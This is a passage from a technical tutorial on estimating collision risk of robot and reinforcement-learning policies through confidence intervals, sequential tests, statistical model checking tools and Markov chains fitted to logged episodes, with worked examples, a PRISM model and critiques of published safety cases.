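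Because four episodes left the explored region, the number of collisions could be anywhere from 6 to 10. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 10 collisions in 100 episodes is 4.9% to 17.6%. Taking the lower end of the interval for 6 collisions and the upper end for 10 gives 2.2% to 17.6%. This combined range still has at least 95% coverage. Each end is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so by the union bound (or Bonferroni correction), the probability that either is wrong is at most 5%, even though both ends come from the same episodes.

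### When no collision occurs

A good robot will often finish its test without any collision. The engineer then needs only an upper limit and can put the whole 5% error on that side. A robot with risk $p$ completes $n$ episodes without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the zero-failure bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

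The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 episodes the bound is 13.9%. The 16.8% in the table above is higher because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.

| Episodes without a collision | Upper limit at 95% | Upper limit at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
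| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

To claim a risk below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 2,995 episodes without a collision. At 20 seconds each, that is nearly 17 hours of driving, not counting time to reset the robot. The previous section's limit of 1 in 69,000 keeps the chance of a collision in a year to 10%. Demonstrating that limit would take more than 200,000 episodes without a collision, or about 48 days of continuous driving.

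A robot that just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail such a test. If the true risk is 0.05%, half the permitted value, the robot gets through 2,995 episodes without a collision only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. A team that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a robot many times safer than the limit or a longer test that tolerates some collisions. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 episodes with one collision allowed and about 6,300 with two. The team has to choose the number of allowed collisions before the test, as explained below.

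### Choosing the number of episodes in advance

If the engineer wants an estimate within a given error $\varepsilon$ instead of a pass or fail, the Okamoto bound gives a sample size. Okamoto proved in 1959 that $\hat p$ exceeds $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit holds for errors in the other direction. Allowing $\delta/2$ for each side gives

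$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This bound is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, and many tools list it under that name. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 runs. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper-Pearson needs 9,701 runs for the same guarantee, even if $\hat p$ is one half, where the interval is widest.

The bound is especially loose for rare events because it does not depend on $p$. The variance of one episode's outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of the episodes end in a collision and 0.0099 when 1% do. Under the normal approximation, fewer than 400 episodes would bring the error down to 0.01 at a risk of 1%. The approximation is poor for so few collisions, but not poor enough to explain the difference from 18,445.

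Suppose a test has no collisions, and we want to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.1%. The one-sided Okamoto bound requires $\ln(20)/(2\times0.001^2)$, or about 1.5 million episodes, while the zero-failure bound requires only 2,995.

An absolute error is also the wrong target for a small probability. An estimate of 0.1% with an error of one percentage point says little more than that the risk is below 1.1%. It makes more sense to ask for a relative error $r$, so that the estimate is within, say, 20% of the true value. Setting $\varepsilon = rp$ in the normal approximation gives

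$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p},$$

so the expected number of collisions, $np$, has to be about $3.84/r^2$. A relative error of 50% takes about 15 collisions, 20% takes about 96, and 10% takes 384. At a true risk of 1%, the last figure means some 38,000 episodes. Simulation techniques that make rare events more frequent can reduce this number, and a later section describes them.

A pilot test can save episodes when the risk is unknown but probably not near one half. Budde and colleagues describe a two-step scheme that uses part of the allowed error probability for a rough interval, then sizes the main test for the value in that interval that needs the most episodes. Suppose the engineer treats the 100 episodes as a pilot and allots it an error probability of 1%, which gives a 99% interval with an upper end of about 15%. With the remaining 4%, estimating the risk to within 0.01 then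 takes about 5,500 further episodes instead of 9,701.

### Stopping before the planned end

Testing robots is slow, so engineers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test makes this possible if the question is whether the risk is acceptable. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk $p_0$ and an unacceptable risk $p_1$. After each episode, the engineer computes how much better the unacceptable value explains the results so far:

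$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With a 5% probability for each kind of wrong decision, the test ends with "unacceptable" once $\Lambda$ reaches 19 and with "acceptable" once it falls to 1/19. The robot keeps driving more episodes while $\Lambda$ is between these two values.

With $p_0=1\%$ and $p_1=5\%$, each collision multiplies $\Lambda$ by 5, and each episode without one multiplies it by 0.96. A robot that never collides passes after 72 episodes, and each collision delays passing by about 39 episodes. If the wheeled robot's six collisions were evenly spaced, the test would end at the fourth, around episode 67, with the result "unacceptable". By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 107 episodes on average if the true risk is 1%, and 64 if it is 5%. A fixed-length test with the same error probabilities takes 181 episodes.

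The guarantee does not cover robots whose risk lies between the two values, so such a robot can get either verdict. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound provided that wrong answers are allowed in this range. The test also returns only a decision, and an engineer can't rely on the coverage of an ordinary confidence interval computed from the final counts.

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of episodes, $n$, was chosen without looking at the results. Suppose an engineer plans to show that the risk is below 0.1% by running 2,995 episodes without a collision, but sees one. The engineer then continues to about 4,740 episodes, where a test planned for that length would allow one collision. A robot whose risk is exactly 0.1% passes at the first check 5.0% of the time and at the second check another 2.6% of the time. The overall error probability is therefore 7.6%, although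 each check on its own has an error probability of 5%.

The more often an engineer checks the interval to decide whether to stop, the more likely the reported interval is to exclude the true probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an engineer who can keep running episodes indefinitely can always get a wrong answer this way. The paper uses the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value as data accumulate. It implies that $\hat p$ will repeatedly drift outside any boundary of the usual width around the true probability. An engineer who stops at such a moment reports an interval that excludes the true probability, whether it is a Clopper-Pearson or a Wald interval.

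Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also bias the estimate, even though the engineer isn't waiting for a favorable value. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when $\hat p$ is close to 0. If testing stops when the interval is at most ten percentage points wide, a robot without collisions finishes after 36 episodes, while one with a few collisions has to continue. If a robot avoids collisions early by chance, the engineer stops testing it sooner and never collects the later episodes that might have corrected the estimate.

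One sound way to check the data before all the episodes are finished is to fix the checkpoints in advance and divide the allowed error probability among them. With checks after 100, 200, 400 and 800 episodes, each interval is allowed an error probability of 1.25% instead of 5%. If the robot has had no collisions after 100 episodes, the upper limit on its collision probability is then 4.3% instead of 3.0%.

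The second is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that contains the true value at every moment with a total probability of at least 95%. Kueffner and colleagues build one from a Beta distribution. For each candidate value $q$, they compare how well $q$ explains the whole sequence of outcomes with how well a set of running predictions does, each made from the earlier outcomes only. They discard $q$ once the predictions do better by a factor of more than $1/\delta$. If $q$ is the true value, the probability of ever discarding it is at most $\delta$. Starting from a uniform distribution, the rule for one collision probability simplifies to keeping every $q$ with

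$$\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{n+1}.$$

For 6 collisions in 100 episodes, this method gives an interval of 1.0% to 17.5%, compared with 2.2% to 12.6% for Clopper-Pearson. After 100 episodes without a collision, the upper limit is 7.3%, and a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 12,400 collision-free episodes instead of 2,995. In exchange, the engineer can stop at any time and for any reason. That flexibility does not seem worth the extra episodes for a simple pass-or-fail claim about rare collisions, where fixing the number of episodes in advance or planning a few checks will usually require fewer. Kueffner and colleagues' main result, an average fiftyfold reduction in samples, concerns MDPs with unknown transition probabilities and does not apply to collision counts.

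### Which tools keep their stated confidence

Users of statistical model checkers often let the tool choose the interval. In 2024, Budde and colleagues surveyed the tools' default settings. When the user sets the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this use a sound method for probabilities, and three of those five use the inefficient Okamoto bound. When the user sets the desired error, two of ten tools use a sound method, and both use the Okamoto bound.

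| Tool | User sets the number of runs | User sets the error |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.8.1 | Student's t, unsound | Student's t until narrow enough, unsound |
| UPPAAL SMC 5.0.0 | Clopper-Pearson, sound | Clopper-Pearson until narrow enough, unsound |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson, sound | Wald until narrow enough, unsound |
| FIG 1.3 | Wilson, unsound | Student's t until narrow enough, unsound |
| SBIP | Normal, unsound | Okamoto, sound |
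| Plasma Lab | Okamoto, sound | Okamoto, sound |
| SMC Storm | Not offered | Chen's method, no full proof |

Student's t interval is the normal interval with a slightly larger multiplier, so it also has zero width after a test without collisions. In Chen's method, the number of runs depends on the results so far. Budde and colleagues computed the method's coverage and found no case where it fell below the intended confidence level, but nobody has proved that it never does.

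How much this matters depends on $p$ and the number of runs. With tens of thousands of runs and a risk of 20%, all these intervals nearly coincide. They diverge when only a few runs contain a collision, as is normal for a robot that is nearly ready for release.

Budde and colleagues also measured coverage on 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards, such as the average cost of a run. With a nominal confidence of 95%, the normal interval's coverage fell to 90.8% on the worst problem, and to 72.3% when sampling stopped once the interval was narrow enough. These figures do not apply directly to collision probabilities, but they show that the shortfall also occurs on realistic models.

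In response, the researchers changed their tool, modes, which is part of the Modest Toolset. Since version 3.1.281, it has used Clopper-Pearson by default for probabilities. When the user specifies an error, modes computes the number of runs needed in the worst case and then performs exactly that many. Users of the other tools can get the same guarantee by setting the number of runs themselves, counting those that contained a collision, and computing the Clopper-Pearson interval in any statistics package.

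### Deep statistical model checking

The episodes can come from the robot or from any simulator. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, draw them from a formal model, an MDP, in which the trained network chooses the actions. At each step, the model checker passes the current state to the network, receives an action, and draws the next state from the MDP's transition probabilities. It needs no access to the network's parameters. Each run counts as one trial.

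The test problem was Racetrack, in which a car has to cross a grid map without hitting a wall. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the rules used in this line of work. The state is the car's position and velocity. In each step, the policy picks one of nine accelerations (−1, 0 or 1 in each of two directions). The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the acceleration has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity.

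The probability of a collision depends on both the network's choices and the slippery road. Suppose the car drives straight at a wall three cells ahead at a speed of two cells per step, and the network brakes in every step from now on. Each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1. If the first attempt fails, the car can no longer stop in time. If it succeeds, the car hits the wall only if the next two attempts both fail. The probability of a crash is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 10.9%. If the network had started braking one cell earlier, the probability would have been 2.0%, so braking one cell late makes a crash about five times as likely.

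The Racetrack experiments measured the risk caused by the network, compared the network with the best possible policy, and tested whether further training helps. An ordinary model checker computed the best policy on maps small enough to handle. Heat maps of the crash probability, estimated separately from different starting positions, showed where each network was dangerous. Some networks were highly unsafe even though the usual measures of training progress did not show it. In her dissertation, Klauck adds a scalability study on larger Racetrack problems and describes the method as lightweight.

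*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why such measures can mislead. The researchers trained networks to imitate a slow but strong planning algorithm. The standard check is how often the network picks the same action as the planner on a set of test states. But a policy can nearly always be right and still make its few mistakes at crucial moments. If the wheeled robot chose well in 199 of the 200 steps in each episode and turned into the door frame in the other, 99.5% of its decisions would be right, but every episode would end in a collision. The researchers therefore used statistical model checking to estimate the results of whole runs, and generated more training data when the network fell short of the planner.

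Simulating 9,701 runs takes little computing time, while the same number on a physical robot would take more than two days of driving. The difficult part is getting the model. Mazouni and colleagues point out that deep statistical model checking requires a formal, executable model of the task, which the original implementation reads in the JANI format.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a formal model. This Python tool runs a trained policy in any environment that uses Gymnasium, the common programming interface for reinforcement learning, and treats the environment as a black box. It automatically selects a statistical method and computes confidence intervals, either for a fixed budget of episodes or until the estimate has converged. Without a formal model, the engineer cannot compare the policy with a provably best one, but still gets a confidence interval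 for its behavior in the simulator the team already uses.

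## Building a Markov chain from the episodes and checking it

A count of unsafe episodes uses only how each episode ended, but the robot's log also records where the robot was along the way. An engineer can fit a Markov chain to that log and query it with a model checker. If the engineer only wants to know how often the robot collides, the fitted chain gives the same figure as counting. The chain is useful for other questions, but its answers to them depend on assumptions that counting doesn't need.

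### From logged episodes to a PRISM model

The engineer first chooses a few abstract states. For the wheeled robot, suppose these are Clear (more than one meter from the nearest obstacle), Near (within one meter), and the terminal states Goal, Exit and Collision, where an episode ends. The engineer logs the state once per second, so the limit of 200 control steps corresponds to 20 transitions. All 100 episodes start in Clear.

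Next, the engineer counts how often each state followed each other state:

| From | Clear | Near | Goal | Exit | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 60 | 76 | 4 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Near | 40 | 120 | 14 | 0 | 6 | 180 |

The totals can be used to check the log. The robot was in Clear 100 times at the start of an episode, 900 times after a step in Clear and 40 times after a step in Near. These add up to 1,040, which matches the number of departures in the first row.

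Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated transition probabilities. For example, the chance of going from Near to Collision within a second is 6/180, or 3.3%. These are maximum-likelihood estimates, so no other probabilities would make the logged transitions more likely. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that a chain built this way from a single run is the only one that maximizes the likelihood of that run, apart from differences in states and transitions that the run's first state cannot reach.

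In the language of PRISM, the model is:

```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0; // Clear, Near, Goal, Exit, Collision
  [] s=0 -> 900/1040:(s'=0) + 60/1040:(s'=1)
          + 76/1040:(s'=2) + 4/1040:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 40/180:(s'=0) + 120/180:(s'=1)
          + 14/180:(s'=2) + 6/180:(s'=4);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
label "collision" = (s=4);
```

Entering fractions avoids rounding errors that could keep a row from adding up to 1. For the query `P=? [ F "collision" ]`, with $x_C$ and $x_N$ as the answers from Clear and from Near, the checker has to solve

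$$140\,x_C = 60\,x_N, \qquad 60\,x_N = 40\,x_C + 6.$$

The solution is 6% from Clear and 14% from Near.

### Why the first answer equals the raw frequency

The 6% collision probability from Clear exactly matches the 6 collisions in 100 episodes, and the two will always match under the conditions below. We derived this result ourselves.

Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $N_i$ the total of row $i$, and $s_j$ the number of episodes that start in $j$. Each time the robot was in a non-terminal state $j$, it had either started there or just made a transition into it. If every episode ends in a terminal state, the robot also left $j$ as often as it was there. With $\hat P(i,j)=N_{ij}/N_i$, this gives

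$$N_j = s_j + \sum_i N_{ij} = s_j + \sum_i N_i\,\hat P(i,j),$$

where the sums run over the non-terminal states.

Now suppose a computer simulates the fitted chain $n$ times from the same starts. The expected number of visits to each state, $v_j$, satisfies $v_j = s_j + \sum_i v_i\,\hat P(i,j)$. These are the same equations. They have only one solution, because the chain can reach a terminal state from every state the robot visited. So $v_j = N_j$, and the expected number of simulated runs that end in a collision is

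$$\sum_i v_i\,\hat P(i,\text{Collision}) = \sum_i N_{i,\text{Collision}} = K,$$

the number of collisions in the test. Dividing by $n$ gives the raw frequency.

The derivation doesn't use the Markov property, and it works for any number of abstract states. If the engineer split Near into ten narrower bands, the answer would still be 6%. The 1,220 transitions therefore don't make this estimate more precise. If the engineer repeated the whole test, the chain's answer would vary exactly as much as the collision count, so the 95% interval is still 2.2% to 12.6%.

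The result holds only if every episode ends in a terminal state. If ten of the episodes that went from Clear to Goal had timed out in Clear, and their records ended there, the chain would give 6.7%. This is the same result as if the engineer had deleted those ten episodes, because the fitted chain continues from Clear with the usual risk. Adding a terminal state for time-outs brings the estimate back to 6%.

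The equality also no longer holds when the query has a step limit. All six collisions happened within 20 seconds, but `P=? [ F<=20 "collision" ]` returns 4.7%, because 18% of the chain's runs are still going after 20 transitions, while every real episode had ended by then. A real robot gets closer to its goal as it drives, but in the chain, the chance of reaching the goal in the next second depends only on whether the robot is in Clear or Near. If the engineer includes the elapsed time in the state, the bounded query returns 6% again.

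### What the chain adds to the count

The 14% risk from Near is new information, since no episode started there. Of the 60 times the robot left Near, it collided 6 times, reached the goal 14 times, and returned to Clear 40 times. The risk from Clear was 6%, so the risk from Near is (6 + 40 × 0.06)/60 = 0.14. This calculation uses all 100 episodes to work out what happens after a return to Clear, including those in which the robot never came near an obstacle.

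The engineer can use this figure to estimate the risk for a different start distribution. If 30% of real tasks begin within a meter of an obstacle, the overall risk is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 14%, or 8.4%. This assumes that a robot placed next to an obstacle behaves like one that drove there. The upper end of the range described earlier comes from the query for a collision or an exit, which returns 10% from Clear and 16.7% from Near.

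The chain also lets us estimate how a design change would affect the risk. Suppose a better brake would have prevented half of the collisions, and the robot would have backed away instead. If we move 3 of the 6 Near-to-Collision transitions to Near-to-Clear, the collision risk starting from Clear falls to 3.1%. It is slightly above 3% because the robot drives on after backing away in those three cases and can still collide later.

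Alternatively, suppose the robot kept more distance and entered Near half as often. Moving 30 of the 60 Clear-to-Near transitions to Clear-to-Clear gives 3.3%. On these numbers the two changes are about equally good, which the engineer could not have learned from the collision count alone.

Both results assume the rest of the robot's behavior stays the same, but a policy retrained to brake earlier might also spend more time near obstacles. The what-if figures come from the same six collisions as the original estimate, so they are at least as uncertain in relative terms. They can help an engineer decide what to try next, but a new policy still needs its own test.

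### Risk levels and mission length

Dong and colleagues used more distance bands in the chain they fitted to a simulated robot's episodes. In their "negligible-risk" state, the robot is at least 3 meters from the nearest obstacle. Three states of increasing risk cover shorter distances, starting with 2 to 3 meters and 1 to 2 meters, and a fifth state represents a crash. Dong and colleagues assumed that every mission starts in the negligible-risk state.

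They combined their chain, which has no goal state, with a second chain that has two states, "progressing" and "terminated". If the average mission in the test data lasts $\ell$ transitions, the second chain ends the mission with probability $1/\ell$ at each step. Safety is the probability that the mission terminates without a crash.

This construction assumes a mission is equally likely to end at any risk level, so its result can differ from the raw frequency. The wheeled robot's episodes last 12.2 transitions on average, and the construction gives a collision probability of 6.1%. This is close to the raw frequency because the wheeled robot finishes at nearly the same rate from Clear as from Near.

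If the goal were instead always in open space, the 14 robots that finished from Near would have to return to Clear first. The mission-length chain would then give 5.1%, although 6 of the 100 episodes would still end in a collision, because it would end some missions while the robot was next to an obstacle and still at risk. A goal state avoids this error and requires no extra data.

Dong and colleagues used the chain mainly for properties that are harder to determine from a list of outcomes. "Robustness" is the probability of completing the mission after reaching the highest risk level short of a crash. "Resilience" measures how far and how long the robot strays from negligible risk during a successful mission. "Detection" is based on the number of steps before the robot first reaches the highest risk level. They also defined a recovery time but left it out of the experiments because PRISM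 and Storm could not compute the nested query it requires.

To find out how many trajectories the chain needed, the researchers increased the sample to 500 from one policy. They judged that sample size had little effect on the results, especially from 300 trajectories on, and used 300 in their later experiments. They did not compute a confidence interval but cited a published method for doing so.

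Stable results are weak evidence of precision, because each new episode changes a running average less than the one before. If the true crash probability is 6%, the estimate after 300 episodes has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Adding 200 more episodes typically changes the estimate by only 0.9 points, which is hardly visible on a graph from 0 to 100%. After 18 crashes in 300 episodes, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 3.6% to 9.3%.

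Dong and colleagues also tested a well-trained policy with increasing noise on the sensor readings, varying the noise parameter from 0.1 to 2.0. Safety and robustness fell as the noise grew, roughly in line with the share of successful missions. The resilience score improved, even though the robot crashed more often. One explanation they offer is that most missions with poor resilience ended in a crash, and their definition of resilience excludes crashed missions. Any score computed only from successful episodes can improve as a robot gets worse, so an assessor should look at the crash probability first.

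### A fitted chain as part of a safety case

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle should also avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The requirements are a success probability of at least 60%, at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a limit on the collision probability, which is 10% in the formal version of the requirements.

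The development team ran 1,000 trials with random positions. A separate verification team then ran 500 more, and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 meters from the obstacle. The verification team also ran 5,000 trials to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, then checked the chain with PRISM. The abstract state combined the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones.

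| | Development, 1,000 trials | Random starts, 500 trials | Starts near obstacle, 250 trials | Chain built from 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The development team's collision figure contains some mistake or an unexplained calculation, since 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions.

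Imrie and colleagues interpret the results for random starts as supporting the conclusion that the vehicle meets the requirements. However, 304 successes in 500 trials (60.8%) are not enough to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the 60% minimum. The one-sided lower confidence limit is about 57%, and a vehicle with a success probability of exactly 60% would do at least this well in 37% of such tests.

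The chain does not show that the vehicle meets the 60% minimum either. Each trial ended at the goal, in a collision or when the energy ran out, and the chain treats all three as terminal states. If the chain has the same starting distribution as the trials, its 60.4% is the raw success rate, 3,020 out of 5,000. The lower confidence limit is then about 59%. The vehicle would have needed about 3,058 successes, or 61.2%, to show that it meets the minimum. If the true probability is only slightly above 60%, 5,000 trials will usually be too few to show this. At an observed rate of 60.4%, it would take around 40,000 trials.

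The evidence for the collision requirement is stronger. With 27 collisions in 500 random trials, the one-sided upper limit is 7.4%, which is below 10%. For starts near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 trials give an upper limit of about 11%, so these trials don't show that the requirement is met there.

For these starts, Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the success requirement and the limit on time in unsafe zones, and advise revisiting the plans for training and testing. That advice is sensible, although a success rate of 57.6% does not prove that the vehicle fails the success requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score this low or lower in about 24% of such tests.

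The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table contains averages. A vehicle that averages 15.5 steps in these zones could still spend 60 steps there in one mission out of ten. The team could instead have counted the missions in which the vehicle spent more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.

The printed formulas also appear to swap two labels. The state definition uses $m=2$ for a collision and $m=3$ for reaching the goal, but the formulas require $m=2$ with a probability of at least 0.6 and $m=3$ with a probability of at most 0.1. As written, they require the vehicle to collide in most missions and rarely reach the goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the calculation.

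The formula for time in unsafe zones has another problem. It adds up the time until the vehicle reaches a single target state. By the usual definition, a run that never reaches that state counts as infinite, so the expected value would be infinite with either of the two labels. The finite value of 17.52 presumably comes from a query that stops at any terminal state. Reviewers of such a safety case should ask for the PRISM files as well as the formulas.

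### Abstract states that hide something important

Grouping states too coarsely doesn't affect the 6% from Clear, but it can distort the chain's other results. Suppose the robot always enters Near driving toward an obstacle and turns away before it returns to Clear. Suppose also that it is driving toward an obstacle in 100 of the 180 Near records and driving away in the other 80, and that all six collisions and all 14 arrivals at the goal come from the first group.

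If the engineer splits the Near state by direction, a robot driving toward an obstacle has a 14% risk of reaching an unsafe state. A robot driving away always returns to Clear, so its risk is 6%. The unsplit chain gives both robots 14%, so an engineer who used it to decide when to trigger an emergency stop would stop many robots that were already driving away.

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) used an abstraction of this kind in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*. Their agent crosses a grid of 36 cells while a second agent learns to collide with it. After 2,000 training episodes, they built a Markov chain from the next 100, in which each state records only the agent's own cell. The agent can see its opponent in a neighboring cell and may change its action in response, so its next move can depend on the opponent's position, which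 the chain leaves out. The probability computed for a cell is therefore an average over the opponent's positions in those episodes, and it may be wrong when the opponent is one cell away.

We can check the chain against the log by counting the episodes that entered Near. In the wheeled robot's chain, the probability of ever entering Near is 60/140, so about 43 of the 100 episodes should have done so. Suppose only 25 did, because the robot went back and forth between Clear and Near in a few episodes. Since all 6 collisions came from Near, 6 of those 25 episodes ended in a collision. The collision risk after first entering Near would then be 24%, and the chain's 14% would be misleading.

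Imrie and colleagues' data would allow a similar check. Their abstract state includes the distance to the obstacle, so they could query the chain for starts at 0.2 to 0.3 meters and compare the result with the outcomes of the 250 trials that began there. If the difference exceeded sampling error, the abstract state would be missing something relevant, such as the vehicle's heading.

Adding heading, speed or time to the state makes the Markov property more plausible but spreads the same data over more rows. With three headings and three speeds, the two non-terminal states become 18. Near is split into nine of these, so its 180 records average 20 per state.

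### Transitions that never occurred

The maximum-likelihood estimate for a transition that never occurred is zero. If none of the 100 episodes had contained a collision, the chain would have had no path to Collision, and PRISM would have returned a risk of exactly 0, whereas the zero-failure bound for the same data is 3%.

The actual log has a gap of this kind, since the robot never went directly from Clear to Collision in 1,040 observations. A slow robot a meter from a wall cannot hit it within a second, but someone may open a door into its path. The 95% upper limit for this transition is 0.29% per second. With that value in the model, the risk from Clear rises from 6% to 8.7%.

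Laplace smoothing removes the zeros by adding a small constant to every count. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses it to make every estimated probability positive, but its purpose is to measure how quickly a chain's state stops depending on where it started. Adding 1 to each of the ten counts in the wheeled robot's table raises the estimated risk from 6% to 7.3%. The increase depends on how many states the engineer chose, and smoothing also adds transitions that may be physically impossible. It seems better to decide for each zero whether the transition could happen. Dong and colleagues note that domain knowledge and traditional hazard analysis can contribute to a chain, and both could inform these decisions.

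Some methods rule out unseen transitions by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) makes this assumption because answering questions without a time limit requires some information about the system. If every possible transition had a probability of at least 1%, the chance of missing a direct collision in 1,040 tries would be about 3 in 100,000. With a minimum of 0.1%, it would be 35%. The assumption is reasonable for a protocol that retries a fixed share of its messages, but nobody knows the minimum for a robot's rare collisions, and choosing one would mean assuming part of the result being estimated.

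### Errors that grow with the horizon

Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over a long run. Suppose the true collision risk is 0.0003 per control step and the model uses 0.0004. The model then gives a collision probability of 7.7% instead of 5.8% over 200 steps, and 55% instead of 45% over 2,000 steps.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) derives a general limit on this error. RECREG is a method for training a robot safely, in which a second policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that looks too risky. In one version, the algorithm judges the risk by estimating transition probabilities from visit counts and applying model checking to the estimated model.

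The error for each state-action pair is the largest difference between the true and estimated probability of any set of next states. If this error is at most $\alpha$ for every pair, the probabilities of whole paths differ by at most $\alpha t$ after $t$ steps. Estimating the next-state probabilities for each pair to within $\varepsilon/H$ therefore keeps the total error within $\varepsilon$ over a horizon of $H$ steps. The number of visits that guarantees this grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$, so doubling the horizon requires four times as many visits to each pair.

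With five states, a horizon of 20 transitions and an allowed error of one percentage point, each row of the wheeled robot's transition matrix has to be accurate to within 0.0005. Reaching that accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 64 million visits to each state, using the constants in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof. Estimating a single collision probability to within one percentage point takes 18,445 episodes under Okamoto's bound.

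The guarantee requires a lot of data because it covers the worst case for every starting state and every event within the horizon. When a chain is fitted to complete episodes and the query is about those same episodes, its errors partly cancel out, so the robot's 6% estimate has ordinary binomial uncertainty and doesn't get less precise with each transition. The worst-case bound matters when an engineer changes the starting states, alters some transitions or extrapolates to longer missions.

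In experiments on small grid worlds and similar tasks, RECREG nearly always reached its safety target, and most of the shortfalls occurred in larger state spaces. To allow for estimation error, it permits an action only if the estimated risk is below the limit by at least the error margin. An assessor can apply the same rule to a fitted chain. If the limit is 10% and the error could be three percentage points, the estimate must be 7% or less to support a claim that the risk is within the limit.

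### Confidence intervals on the checked property

Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, provide a tool that turns transition counts into a confidence interval for the result of a query. The underlying theory is in Calinescu, Ghezzi and Johnson (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, which is the method that Dong and colleagues pointed to. The user enters counts instead of probabilities. FACT then works in four steps:

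1. It uses PRISM to derive a formula for the query in terms of the unknown transition probabilities.
2. It computes simultaneous confidence intervals for the probabilities in each row. With $m$ rows and an overall confidence of 95%, each row gets a confidence of $0.95^{1/m}$.
3. It searches these intervals for the lowest and highest values of the formula.
4. If the user asks for it, FACT tries other ways of dividing the confidence among the rows. In earlier case studies, this made the final interval up to 14% narrower.

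In one example, an online service responded 3,747 times and timed out 125 times. After a time-out, the program retries with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. If $x_1$ is the probability of a response and $x_2$ that of a time-out, the probability of never getting a response is $9x_2/(10x_1+9x_2)$. The point estimate of this probability is 2.9%, and an exact binomial interval for $x_2$ gives it a range of roughly 2.4% to 3.5%.

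Calinescu and colleagues report that in many of their scenarios, a chain built from point estimates appeared to meet the requirements, but the intervals supported this only at confidence levels too low to be acceptable. Their case studies covered software and communication protocols, where an engineer can often read the possible transitions from the code. This isn't possible for a robot among people and furniture.

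Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, also learn an interval for each transition probability. These intervals define an uncertain MDP, which represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within them. Fixing the policy turns the uncertain MDP into an interval Markov chain, and the model checker can then compute the highest collision probability of any chain within the intervals.

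One of the two methods solves Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of the Okamoto bound, for the error. After $N$ visits to a state, the interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma)/(2N)}$ to either side of each estimated probability, where $\gamma$ is the permitted error probability. To cover the whole model, the engineer has to divide $\gamma$ by the number of uncertain transitions. The paper as printed appears to divide the interval width instead, which would make the intervals narrower when they should become wider.

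Applying such methods to the wheeled robot's eight observed transitions shows how much precision they can lose. We did these calculations ourselves, and FACT's simultaneous intervals would give somewhat different numbers.

| Method, at 95% confidence | Collision probability from Clear |
|---|---|
| Direct count, Clopper-Pearson | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition, then best and worst case | 0.6% to 30% |
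| Hoeffding interval for each transition, then best and worst case | about 0% to 77% |

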